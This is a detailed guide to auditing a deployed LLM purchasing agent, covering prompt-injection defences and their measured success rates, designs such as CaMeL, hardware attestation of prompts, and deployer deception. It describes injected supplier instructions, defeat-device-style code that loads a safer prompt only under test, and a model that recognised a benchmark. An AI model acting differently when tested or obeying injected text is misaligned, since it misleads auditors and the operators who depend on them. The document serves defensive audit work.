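Random sampling can easily miss a brief change. Suppose the tip about large packs stays on the wiki for two days before someone removes it. It would affect 48 of the roughly 2,200 runs in three months, and a random sample of 25 runs would miss all of them more than half the time.

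The auditor can do much better by sorting the record by slot. If employees edited the supplier notes nine times during the period, there are ten versions, and reading those ten covers the notes in all 2,200 runs. This works for any slot that rarely changes. Supplier emails are nearly all different, so the auditor has to sample them. The sample should also include the prompts behind unusual events, such as the largest orders or the runs that reached the turn limit.

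The prompts from three months of four-turn runs come to about 57 million tokens, or a few hundred megabytes, so storing them is easy. Privacy is a bigger problem, because the record will contain suppliers' prices and employees' emails. The deployer has to restrict who can read it and decide when to delete it.

Recording replaces static review with testing over time, and like a Type 2 report, its findings go out of date once the period ends.

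### Warnings and filters

Many deployers also tell the model not to follow instructions in retrieved material, or use a second model to look for such instructions. Nguyen and colleagues tested several of these defences on five models. They chose tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable, so the rate of successful attacks without a defence is far above the study's overall average.

| Defence | Average share of attacks that succeeded |
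|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Warning in the prompt | 14.3% |
| Markers around retrieved text | About 26% |
| Paraphrasing retrieved text | About 42% |
| Qwen Guard (a filter model) | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard (a filter model) | 44.0% |

A warning is easy to add and reduced successful attacks the most, though about one attack in seven still succeeded. During attacks, the warning raised completion of ordinary tasks by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, probably because the agent was no longer distracted, but lowered it by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B. Markers lowered it by 18.3 points for the same Gemma model. Paraphrasing made two of the five models more vulnerable.

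Qwen Guard and Llama Guard are general safety filters for chats, which may be why they did poorly here. Anthropic's filters target injections specifically and cut the strongest attacker's success against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters.

An auditor can confirm that a warning or filter is present by reading the code and prompts, but only tests can show how well it works with this model and these documents. Those tests need repeating whenever the deployer changes the model. They should include harmless documents as well as attacks, because a filter that looks for malicious text would probably not stop the purchasing handbook.

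### Designs in which retrieved text cannot choose actions

A more ambitious remedy lets the agent read anything but prevents what it reads from determining its actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes one such system, CaMeL, which uses two models. The first sees the user's request but not the retrieved text, and writes a short program of tool calls. The second extracts values, such as a price, from the retrieved text but has no tools. An ordinary interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the deployer's rules before each call. A rule might forbid sending stock figures to an address that came from an email.

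For the restocking agent, the program could have five steps:

1. Read the stock counts and outstanding orders.
2. For each low item, calculate the quantity needed to reach its target level.
3. Request prices from at most three approved suppliers.
4. Have the second model extract the price from each reply.
5. Order the calculated quantity from the cheapest supplier.

A supplier's email can affect the price in step 4, but it can't add a sixth step. An instruction in the email to "always order the largest pack" would have no effect either, because step 2 calculates the quantity without reading the email.

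Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) describe simpler designs based on the same principle in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. In one, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. In another, the model only picks an action from a fixed menu and never receives the results. Restocking is so repetitive that the deployer could write the five steps once in ordinary code and use a model only to extract prices. The auditor could then read the whole plan in advance. If a model writes a new program for each run, the auditor can still read the interpreter and its rules, but has to sample the programs.

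The protection can make an agent much less useful. Debenedetti and colleagues report that an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for one without it. The loss was much larger in the tests by Ma and colleagues described earlier, where CaMeL cut one model's completion rate by more than half. The loss probably depends on how far the agent can plan before it reads anything. An agent investigating a supplier's complaint has to read the complaint before it can plan its next step, whereas the restocking agent can plan its steps before it starts.

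These designs restore much of the value of static review, because the auditor can establish from the code that a supplier's email can't trigger a new action. They don't guarantee that the data extracted from the email is right. A supplier could quote $20 a box in an email and charge $40 on the invoice, and the agent would place the order as planned. The code should compare the extracted price with an agreed price list or an expected range.

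They also depend on the deployer sorting the slots correctly. CaMeL treats the text that the planning model reads as trusted. The restocking agent's scaffold copies the supplier notes into the system prompt. If the deployer added CaMeL without changing that, the planning model would read "always order the largest pack" as part of its instructions and could write it into the program. For CaMeL to protect against the notes, the deployer would have to move them to the second model or turn them into a form.

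## Checking that the reviewed files are the ones running

The auditor's conclusions about the restocking agent depend mostly on files that its owner supplied. That leaves open whether the running agent uses these files and whether it also uses others.

The answer to both questions could be no because of the agent's environment variable. Suppose the owner gives the auditor a file containing the rewritten prompt, with its limit of three suppliers. The auditor fills in the worksheet and finds that the stated goal is bounded. But the variable on the company's server selects a second file, which the auditor has never seen and which still contains "at the lowest possible cost". This could happen without anyone lying, for example if an engineer switched to the old prompt while fixing a fault and forgot to switch back.

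An auditor who reads the scaffold will find the variable and can ask for the second file, but has to check the variable's current value on the server.

### The Grok incidents of 2025

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt early on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had bypassed the company's review process for prompts. xAI promised extra checks and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub.

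The published prompts did not explain why Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler in July. xAI traced the posts to an update late on 7 July to code "upstream" of the bot. The update added obsolete instructions and was live for 16 hours, according to the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI identified the harmful lines through experiments that included ablations (removing parts of the instructions to see what changes). One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another was an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model, as reported in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

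Before xAI explained this, the published prompt was the only evidence outsiders had. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed to a recent instruction in it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Willison (2026) blogged the same guess and corrected it two days later, noting that the lines xAI blamed had never appeared in its published prompts. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison suggested updating it automatically whenever the company deployed a new prompt.

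xAI's account may be incomplete, since outsiders couldn't repeat its experiments. The developer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that a prompt change alone would push other companies' models into such behaviour. But if xAI's account is right, Grok received instructions that its published prompt did not contain.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), Anthropic publishes the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps but leaves out the descriptions of various tools, which the model also receives.

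Publishing the code as well doesn't prove that the program people download came from it, and may not show what earlier versions did. In July 2026, users discovered that xAI's coding agent, Grok Build, could upload an entire directory to the company's storage. xAI disabled the feature and released the program's code, including its prompt templates. Willison counted 844,530 lines, all in a single commit (a saved version of the files), so the repository contains no record of what the program did a week earlier.

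### From the files to the running program

An auditor can close this gap one link at a time.

| Link | What it establishes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor copies the files from the deployment system | These files were on that system at that moment | The deployer gave access to the right system |
| A commit hash identifies the version | The auditor's copy matches the version the deployer built | Everything important is in the repository |
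| A signed build record connects the version to a finished program | The build service made the program from that version | The build service is honest and secure |
| A reproducible build does the same without a trusted build service | Anyone who repeats the build gets the same program | The auditor has the same inputs and tools |
| The server reports which program it is running | This program is in use | Nobody has altered the server's own software |
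| The processor signs a report of what it loaded | A genuine chip loaded this program | The chip's keys are safe |

Files that arrive by email may be tidied or out of date. It's better for the auditor to get temporary read-only access to the system that installs the agent, or to watch an engineer export the files. The auditor should record the live environment variables at the same time. A program normally keeps the values it started with, so a setting changed this morning may not affect one that has been running since last week.

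A commit's hash depends on every file in that version and on the commits before it. If the auditor's copy has the same commit hash as the version the deployer built, the two are identical. The hash doesn't cover anything stored elsewhere, such as the environment variable or the wiki page of supplier notes.

Servers often run an image built from the repository rather than the repository itself. A build service makes this image, which contains nearly everything the program needs, by combining the deployer's code with other people's packages. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes several ways a clean repository can still yield a corrupted program. An intruder on the build machine can inject code during the build, an insider can alter the tools or the stored packages, and anyone who can write to the storage can replace the finished program.

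The *Build* track of SLSA, an industry specification, has levels that address mistakes and tampering in stages. Level 1 requires a record of how the software was built, which helps with mistakes. Level 2 requires a hosted service to generate and sign that record, which addresses tampering after the build. Level 3 requires the build service to be hardened against tampering during the build.

GitHub offers signed build records but warns in its documentation that they don't guarantee a program is secure. It also advises developers not to sign individual files such as source code or documentation. A deployer who followed that advice and kept the prompts outside the image could have a signed record for the scaffold and none for the prompts. Packing both prompt files into the image would fix this, although the auditor would still need the value of the environment variable to know which one the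 agent uses.

If a build is reproducible, the auditor can check it without trusting the build service by repeating the build on another machine and comparing the hash of the result with the deployer's. Many real builds fail this test for harmless reasons. Arko and Asad list several, including compilers that insert the build time and tools that process files in varying order. Their product, Kettle, instead runs the build inside protected hardware, which signs a record of the inputs and outputs. The auditor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer rather than the build service.

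A build record doesn't show where a program is running. GitHub's *Strengthen your supply chain with code-to-cloud traceability and SLSA Build Level 3* (2026) states that GitHub can also store deployment records. Partner tools can supply these automatically, but a deployer can also upload one for any program, and an uploaded record is only the deployer's own statement. The auditor can instead query the server for the hash of the image it is running. This catches most mistakes, but a deployer who controls the server could make it return a false answer.

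### Signed reports from hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's administrators can't read or alter through software. As the program starts, the processor computes a hash, called a measurement, of the loaded code and signs a report containing it. Someone elsewhere can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compare the measurement with the expected one. This procedure is called remote attestation.

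Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, is an early large-scale example in AI. It handles requests too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes the software images for its servers and lists their measurements in a public log, and a user's device sends a request only to servers that can prove they are running listed software. This is stricter than a yearly audit because the check happens before any data leaves the device. But Apple designs the phones, the servers and the chips in both, so it can enforce a rule that an ordinary deployer would struggle to impose on its customers' machines.

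A measurement only identifies a program. Imamura points out in *Attestable Audit* (2026) that if the program is secret, an outsider learns only that "something with this digest is running" (a digest is a hash). Someone has to read the program and work out what its measurement should be. The restocking agent's auditor can do this by reading the files, building the program and recording the resulting measurement.

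The signature is only as trustworthy as the keys behind it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, traces each signature back to a root key that AMD holds. It also describes an attack on one generation of AMD chips in which researchers used only software to extract the secret behind the signing keys, which would have let them forge reports. A patch has since closed the attack's entry point, but the incident shows that the secret can be exposed even though AMD's key design was sound.

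Physical access is harder to defend against. SecurityWeek describes an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers placed a device between the processor and its memory and extracted keys from Intel and AMD systems. According to Imamura, the equipment costs less than $1,000. A deployer with its own server room has this access and may have a motive to use it, so Imamura recommends using machines that belong to a neutral third party, such as a cloud company. *TEE Anchor* (2026) addresses a related deception, in which an attacker runs a program on a machine in their possession and passes the machine off as one managed by a trusted organisation. It proposes that the organisation endorse its own machines.

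### Attestation of agents and prompts

Since late 2025, several research projects have applied these methods to AI agents, and some of them cover the prompt. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that hashes an agent's code, model and prompts and combines the hashes into a single signed identity. If the restocking agent ran on Omega, changing its prompt would change its identity even if the code stayed the same. However, Omega also runs the model on protected hardware, while the restocking agent's owner rents its model over the internet. Attesting the owner's server would therefore cover what the server sends to the provider, but not what the provider does with it.

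*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) includes a simpler check that compares a hash of the system prompt with that of the approved version and blocks the agent from running if they differ. This would catch the engineer's forgotten switch. So far the check exists only in a simulation, without signed hardware reports, and it runs once, when a request first enters the system.

A single approved hash works for a prompt template but not for the rendered prompt. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a way to check both when a public agency uses a model to help score grant applications. The hardware measures the approved template at the start, then hashes the full text the model receives for each application. If the agency keeps that text, an auditor can later confirm that it is what the model received. Bicakci also warns that an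 agency maintaining its own list of approved hashes has a conflict of interest, and would prefer an independent body to hold the list.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) keep the prompt secret and prove only that a public safety check ran on each response. They loaded the check into a protected area on Amazon's cloud and had the hardware measure it before loading a private OpenClaw agent. In their simulated attacks, verification detected every altered check, report and response. The protected version took 25% to 38% longer to respond and to run the checks. It also needed a server costing 19 cents an hour instead of one cent, or about $138 instead of $7 for a full month.

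The restocking agent's owner could use the same method for the code in place_order, publishing the $2,000 check and having the hardware prove that this exact code had processed a given order. That would be strong evidence about what the agent is allowed to do but not about its goal, because the prompt would still not be measured. Jin and colleagues also warn that an agent might bypass the check if it can run arbitrary commands inside the protected area, so run_python would have to run outside it.

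Imamura's proposal keeps the files secret and publishes only the results of an automated audit. An analysis program runs inside protected hardware and examines the source code. The hardware then signs the results together with a hash of the code, which produces an audit certificate. A second certificate connects that code to the running program, but the prototype doesn't produce this one. The prototype uses Bandit for the analysis, which missed most of the flaws in the comparison with Agent Audit, so even a genuine audit certificate would provide little information about an agent.

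Imamura points out that a developer could run many audits and show customers only the favourable ones. Customers should therefore specify in advance which audit they require. A certificate for the program also doesn't cover its run-time inputs, which for the restocking agent include the environment variable and the supplier notes.

The rented model is still the hardest part to verify. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists ways a provider could save money unnoticed, including substituting a smaller model or its own cheaper system prompt. It is designed to let customers verify what the provider ran without revealing the model's parameters or any hidden prompts. Bicakci cites an Azure service that already attests to the approved model, software and system prompt. If a provider offers nothing like this, the auditor has to take the provider's word for which model answered.

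### A deployer who wants to mislead

Most of these checks are good at catching mistakes. Volkswagen's diesel cars are an example of deliberate deception. Their software recognised official emissions tests and made the engine run more cleanly during them, so the cars passed when regulators measured their exhaust in a laboratory. The first public evidence of this came in 2014, when researchers measured emissions on ordinary roads.

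Contag and colleagues later explained the mechanism in *How They Did It* (2017) by analysing the engine software. Among other things, the software compared the distance the car had travelled since starting with the distance it would have covered by then in a standard test. If the two stopped matching, the engine switched to its dirtier settings. The researchers then wrote a program to look for such checks automatically, and it flagged possible ones in more than 400 of about 900 software images.

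The case shows that reading the code can expose a deception that standard tests miss. Software that behaves differently under test must contain something that recognises the test, and someone reading the real code may find it. But Volkswagen's check had an innocent name referring to acoustics, and it relied on tables of numbers much like the others in engine software. Contag and colleagues also knew there was something to find, and an auditor who read the same code in 2010 might well have missed it.

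A dishonest deployer could write a similar check for an agent in one line. For example, the restocking agent's scaffold could load the bounded prompt when the supplier addresses belong to a test server, and the old prompt otherwise. The auditor should look for any code that chooses a prompt, a model or a limit according to the date, the machine, the account or the address of another service, and ask the deployer to justify it. Some will be legitimate, since developers routinely use different settings for testing.

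An agent might also behave differently when tested, even without any such code. Fable 5.2 recognised the vending machine benchmark by itself, and reading Andon Labs' scaffold would not have revealed that it would do so. The auditor should therefore compare the agent's behaviour in tests with logs of its ordinary work, much as the road tests did for the cars.

Unannounced inspections and random samples of runs can both miss a brief switch to the old prompt. It's much better for the scaffold to record the prompt's hash on every run and send it to a log that the deployer can't edit. If the deployer might falsify the hashes before sending them, the log also needs hardware attestation.

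Records outside the deployer's control might reveal an agent that the deployer never mentioned, which no hash can do. At four turns a run, the restocking agent's main model should make about 2,880 requests a month. If the provider's logs contain 9,000, the auditor should find out what made the rest. The company's bank records can also reveal purchases that no logged run explains.

Independent records and hashes also let another firm recheck an audit, which would be valuable if anyone doubted the auditor, as in the allegations about Delve.

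How much checking is worth doing depends on what the deployer could gain by cheating. A company that cheated in an audit of its own restocking agent would mostly be deceiving itself, so files from the live system, a commit hash and a log of prompt hashes are probably enough. A company that sells the agent to others and earns a commission from one of the suppliers has a reason to favour that supplier secretly, so its customers could reasonably ask for hardware attestation on a neutral company's machines.

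### Why deployers keep prompts secret

Publishing a prompt would be the simplest way to let others check it, but few companies do this. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that only two of eight leading AI developers, Anthropic and xAI, published system prompts for their main products.

One reason is commercial, since copying a competitor's prompt is far easier than working out which instructions make an agent reliable. Jin and colleagues describe system prompts as proprietary knowledge and consider it unrealistic to make developers open their agents to public audit.

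Another reason is that people may exploit what they read. Bicakci worries that grant applicants who knew the scoring rules would write for the model instead of proposing better research. Suppliers could exploit the restocking agent's instructions in a similar way. If the instructions included a rule to accept any price below $45 a box, every supplier who read them would have good reason to quote $44.

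These are good reasons to keep a prompt from the public and from suppliers, but not from an auditor who has agreed to keep it confidential. Similarly, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already agree to include the system prompt in a report on each model. The report goes to regulators and need not be public.

A non-disclosure agreement is usually enough for an ordinary business agent. It should allow the auditor to quote the sentences that matter, or at least describe them. Otherwise the auditor might find "at the lowest possible cost" in the prompt and be unable to tell customers why the goal is unbounded.

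If the deployer doesn't want copies to leave its office, the auditor can read the files there. The auditor should still compute each file's hash with their own software and take the hashes away. If there is a later dispute, the deployer can produce the file and anyone can use the hash to check whether it is the one the auditor read.

Publishing a hash reveals almost nothing about a long prompt, but it can reveal the contents of a short one. Suppose a file contains only the highest acceptable price, in whole dollars. A supplier could compute the hash of every number from 1 to 100 and see which one matches the published hash. The deployer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before the auditor hashes it.

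On-site review also tends to be slower and shallower, because the auditor may have only a day or two with the files and no way to run scanning software on them. The deployer can solve most of this by letting the auditor install the software on an offline laptop that stays in the office.

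## What the audit report can state about the example agent

After confirming that the restocking agent runs on the files its owner supplied, the auditor can write the report, which gives a separate finding for each of the four claims about a bounded goal. The agent and the test results below are invented.

### The completed audit

| Claim | Evidence | Finding | Confidence | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
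| The stated goal is limited | Two readers' worksheets for both prompt files and the negotiator's instructions; the environment variable's value on the live server | Partly true. A finite purchase satisfies the stock target, but "at the lowest possible cost" has no end state | High for the prompt files, low for the supplier notes, which any employee can edit | Use the rewritten prompt, delete the old file, and replace the notes with a form |
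| The agent's authority is limited | Tool code; the purchasing service's account of what the key permits; a $2,001 order that run_python placed in a test copy | False. The agent can place orders of any size, although its only purchasing tool stops at $2,000 | High | Run run_python in a sandbox with no key or network connection, and get a key that accepts orders only up to $2,000 |
| Running time and spending are limited | Scaffold code; scheduler settings; logs of how each run ended | Partly true. The turn limit ends every run, but nothing enforces the monthly limit, and the ceiling is $57.6 million even without run_python | High | Have place_order check a running total, and set a monthly limit at the bank |
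| The operative goal is limited | 100 test runs with simulated suppliers; three months of logs | Not established | Low either way | No change to the files would settle this. Repeat the tests with the new prompt and after every change of model |

The confidence column shows how sure the auditor is of each finding, not how well the agent did. The auditor can be very sure that the second claim is false because one test order was enough to refute it. If the order had not arrived, the auditor would have had to trace every other route to the purchasing service before writing "true".

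The fourth row is the hardest to fill in. The agent sought a fourth quote in 85 of the 100 runs under the old prompt, which doesn't show an open-ended goal because a model that simply follows instructions would do the same. The test is more informative with the new prompt. If the agent exceeds its limit of three quotes in 6 runs out of 100, the true rate under those conditions is probably between 2% and 13%. The auditor can then report that the model mostly respects the limit with simulated suppliers, though it might behave differently with real ones.

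The deployer should close the run_python route first, because the running total in place_order depends on that route being closed. The deployer could set the bank limit on the same day.

### Two draft opinions

Readers need to know what the auditor saw before they read what the auditor concluded. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, is a good example. It begins by disclosing that the review was relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. It also discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its comments led only to minor changes.

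For the restocking agent as the auditor found it, the evidence supports an opinion like this:

On 1 March, the auditor read the agent's prompts, tool code, settings and orchestration code on the company's server, and ran a copy of the agent with simulated suppliers. The auditor could send requests to the model but not examine its parameters or training. In the auditor's opinion, the controls were not suitably designed to limit the agent's purchases. Code that the agent writes can place orders of any size, and nothing enforces the $20,000 monthly limit. The agent's instructions include an open-ended aim to minimise cost. Each run ends after at most 40 turns. The auditor gives no opinion on what goal guides the model's behaviour.

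The evidence does not support the following, even after the deployer has made every fix:

> The restocking agent has a bounded goal and cannot overspend.

"Has a bounded goal" could refer to the written goal or the operative one, and most readers will assume both. "Cannot overspend" has no amount, period or date. It also seems to rule out waste, but an agent with a perfectly enforced limit could still spend $20,000 a month on paper nobody needs. After the fixes, the auditor could instead write that on 1 June the agent's written goal was limited and its controls were suitably designed to keep purchases within $20,000 a calendar month.

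The opinion depends on what the managers assert. If they assert the first three claims, the auditor would give an adverse opinion before the fixes, because the faults are serious and affect the prompt, the permissions and the spending controls. After the fixes, the auditor could give an unqualified Type 1 opinion, but would need records of the new limits in operation before giving a Type 2 opinion.

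If the managers also asserted the fourth claim, the auditor would not have enough evidence for an unqualified opinion. The managers therefore have a good reason to leave that claim out. Leaving it out is acceptable if the auditor discloses the omission on the first page, where a customer will see it.

### How much a pass should change a buyer's mind

A buyer who sees only the result of an audit can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to trust it. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose the buyer thinks before the audit that an agent has an 80% chance of being bounded in all four senses. Suppose also that bounded agents pass 90% of the time and unbounded ones pass 30% of the time, because auditors miss some faults.

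Out of 1,000 such agents, 800 are bounded and 720 of those pass. Of the 200 unbounded agents, 60 pass. That makes 780 passes, of which 720 are correct:

> 720 ÷ (720 + 60) ≈ 92%

A pass therefore raises the buyer's estimate from 80% to about 92%. Now suppose that deployers of unbounded agents prepare for the audit, for example by switching to a tidier prompt for the week, and pass 80% of the time. Then 160 unbounded agents pass instead of 60:

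> 720 ÷ (720 + 160) ≈ 82%

The audit now provides almost no reassurance, even though the auditor may have worked just as carefully. Unannounced checks and tamper-proof logs make it harder to prepare for an audit, so the difference between the two results is a rough measure of their value.

In both cases, a failure changes the estimate more than a pass does, because the buyer expected a pass. With the first set of numbers, 80 bounded and 140 unbounded agents fail, so the chance that an agent that fails is bounded is 80 in 220, or about 36%. The estimate falls by 44 percentage points after a failure, compared with a rise of 12 after a pass.

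| Bounded agents that pass | Unbounded agents that pass | Chance of being bounded after a pass | Chance of being bounded after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 92% | 36% |
| 90% | 80% | 82% | 67% |
| 50% | 2% | 99% | 67% |

The last row is an exception because a pass there carries more weight than a failure. The audit in that row is so strict that half of all bounded agents fail it. Few companies would volunteer for such an audit, since even a company with a bounded agent would have a 50% chance of failing.

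A failure usually also gives the deployer a specific fact to act on, such as "An order for $2,001 arrived", which is true whatever anyone believed beforehand. A pass means only that the auditor looked in certain places and found nothing serious.

The calculation is most sensitive to the share of unbounded agents that pass, which is also the hardest number to estimate because nobody learns about the faults that auditors miss. One way to estimate it would be to give several auditors copies of an agent with known faults and count how many of the faults they report. This test would not include a deployer who is trying to hide the faults, so the true share is probably higher than this estimate.

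### Grading an audit by the auditor's access

An auditor with more access should miss fewer faults, so several proposals grade audits by access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the categories that later work builds on. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and study the outputs. White-box access covers the model's parameters and internal calculations, and lets the auditor retrain the model to look for hidden abilities. Grey-box access falls between the two. Outside-the-box access covers information about how a company built and deployed the system, including source code, documentation and internal test results.

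When Casper and colleagues were writing, the publicly known voluntary audits of leading models relied on black-box access and a little documentation. They argued that this was not enough. A finite number of queries can reveal failures but cannot rule them out, and a developer who knows the test questions can train a model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

A working auditor disagreed in mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), arguing that an audit should establish whether something is going wrong and leave explaining why to the people who fix it. The auditor also rejected the idea that black-box audits depend on made-up inputs, since auditors can use all the historical data on how a system treated real people.

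The restocking agent's purchase records might show that it has been overstocking paper for months, which no one could learn from the prompt. But if run_python has never placed an order, the records won't show that it can, and an auditor could learn this only from the code and credentials. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system. A review that only reads the agent's prompt, permissions and code would not meet that minimum.

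*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels, based on access, for companies that develop the most capable models. The costs are the paper's own rough estimates.

| Level | Duration | Typical access and evidence | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, some internal information, and heavy reliance on the company's statements | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
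| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, interviews and samples of logs, so that most conclusions rest on direct evidence | Long-running concealment and undisclosed systems | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years | White-box access, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
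| 4. Very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, they considered the first level achievable and expected the second to be ready by mid-year. They described the third as very difficult and the fourth as infeasible for now.

Access has since improved at one developer. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues came out five days later, but the work was done before that arrangement, and they note that they had no such access. Two METR reports on the same company could therefore rest on very different evidence, which a reader who looks only at the evaluator's name would miss.

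### Applying the grades to a deployer

These schemes are for companies that train frontier models, as is METR's proposal for better informing the public about loss-of-control risks from frontier AI development. A deployer doesn't have much of the material they cover. The restocking agent's owner, for example, has no model parameters, training data or training records to show. It would also make no sense to spend $300,000 auditing an agent whose authorised purchases total $240,000 a year.

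The levels don't fit a deployer neatly. The restocking agent's auditor can read the whole scaffold and confirm that the live server runs it, which roughly meets the standard of the second level. For the model, the same auditor may not reach even the first level, which typically includes access to the model's written reasoning and the ability to switch off its safety filters. A single grade would hide this difference, so the auditor should grade each claim separately.

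Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators working inside a developer verify or falsify the developer's stated safety claims and report the results publicly. Much the same format suits the audit of an agent, and the four-claim table follows it, except that the auditor supplies the claims so that the deployer can't avoid having an awkward claim tested by not making it.

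Brundage and colleagues warn of what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor examines one part correctly and then draws a conclusion about the whole. Their warnings apply almost unchanged to audits of agents. One such error comes from configuration drift, when a company changes system prompts, tools, memory or retrieval sources after the audit while the model stays the same. Deployers control most of those things, so the problem is at least as serious for them. Another error is to audit only the best-behaved system. The restocking agent's owner might also have an agent that books travel with no spending limit, and a clean report on the restocking agent would be no evidence about the travel agent. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together, as with the negotiator and the purchasing key.

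They also propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, and that it lapse or go back for review when one of them changes materially. For the restocking agent, the list would include the prompt's hash, the model version and its settings, the tools, the purchasing key's limit and the schedule. There is no consensus yet on which changes are material, and the answer may depend on the claim. If the agent ran every ten minutes instead of every hour, the ceiling on the original agent's spending would rise sixfold, to $345.6 million. With the fixes in place, the agent could still spend only $20,000 a month, so the finding on spending would hold, though the cost of model calls would need to be checked again.

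A deployer may refuse to show the auditor something, such as the orchestration code. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses without a good reason, and an auditor of agents can do the same. Without the orchestration code, the auditor has no basis for assuming that the negotiator is harmless, and should report its authority as unlimited until the deployer shows otherwise.

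### The dispute over limited certificates

Suppose the restocking agent's owner sells it to other companies and obtains a certificate that covers only the code of place_order. The certificate is accurate, since place_order refuses every order above $2,000. People who work on audits disagree about whether such a certificate helps a buyer.

The best argument for a narrow certificate is that the buyer would otherwise usually have only the seller's word. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their lowest level would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields, but they include it because it still provides meaningful evidence compared with self-assessment. A small company can afford a narrow certificate, which shows that someone outside the company tried the control and that it worked. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser adds that new certifications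 earn credibility over several cycles, as auditors compete, vendors learn and buyers ask better questions. That process could never begin if buyers rejected every incomplete certificate.

The best argument against a certificate of limited scope is that a purchasing manager who sees that an independent firm has certified the agent assumes the firm checked whatever matters most. The seller chooses the scope, and will choose the part most likely to pass. A pass then has little more value than in the example where deployers prepare for the audit. Even within the scope, the checking may be superficial. Zeltser warns that some of AIUC-1's controls on safety and social harm depend on judgement, and that a company can satisfy them with documentation alone.

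Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a more basic objection about the developers of frontier models. She values outside evaluators but worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them. The stakes are much lower for an office-supplies agent, but measuring its operative goal presents the same difficulty, so a certificate that called the agent "bounded" would imply a measurement that nobody yet knows how to make.

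Cotra's objection is convincing for the fourth claim but much weaker for the other three. Submitting an order for $2,001 is a settled method of testing whether place_order refuses it. A narrow certificate for such a control is useful to a buyer who understands its limits.

A certificate can leave a buyer worse off than having none if it leads the buyer to drop a safeguard of its own. For example, the purchasing manager might read "certified" and remove the monthly limit at the bank, even though the $2,000 cap applies to each order and not to the monthly total. The certificate should therefore display its main exclusions as prominently as its result, for example: "place_order refuses orders above $2,000. The auditor did not examine other ways of placing orders or the total the agent can spend."
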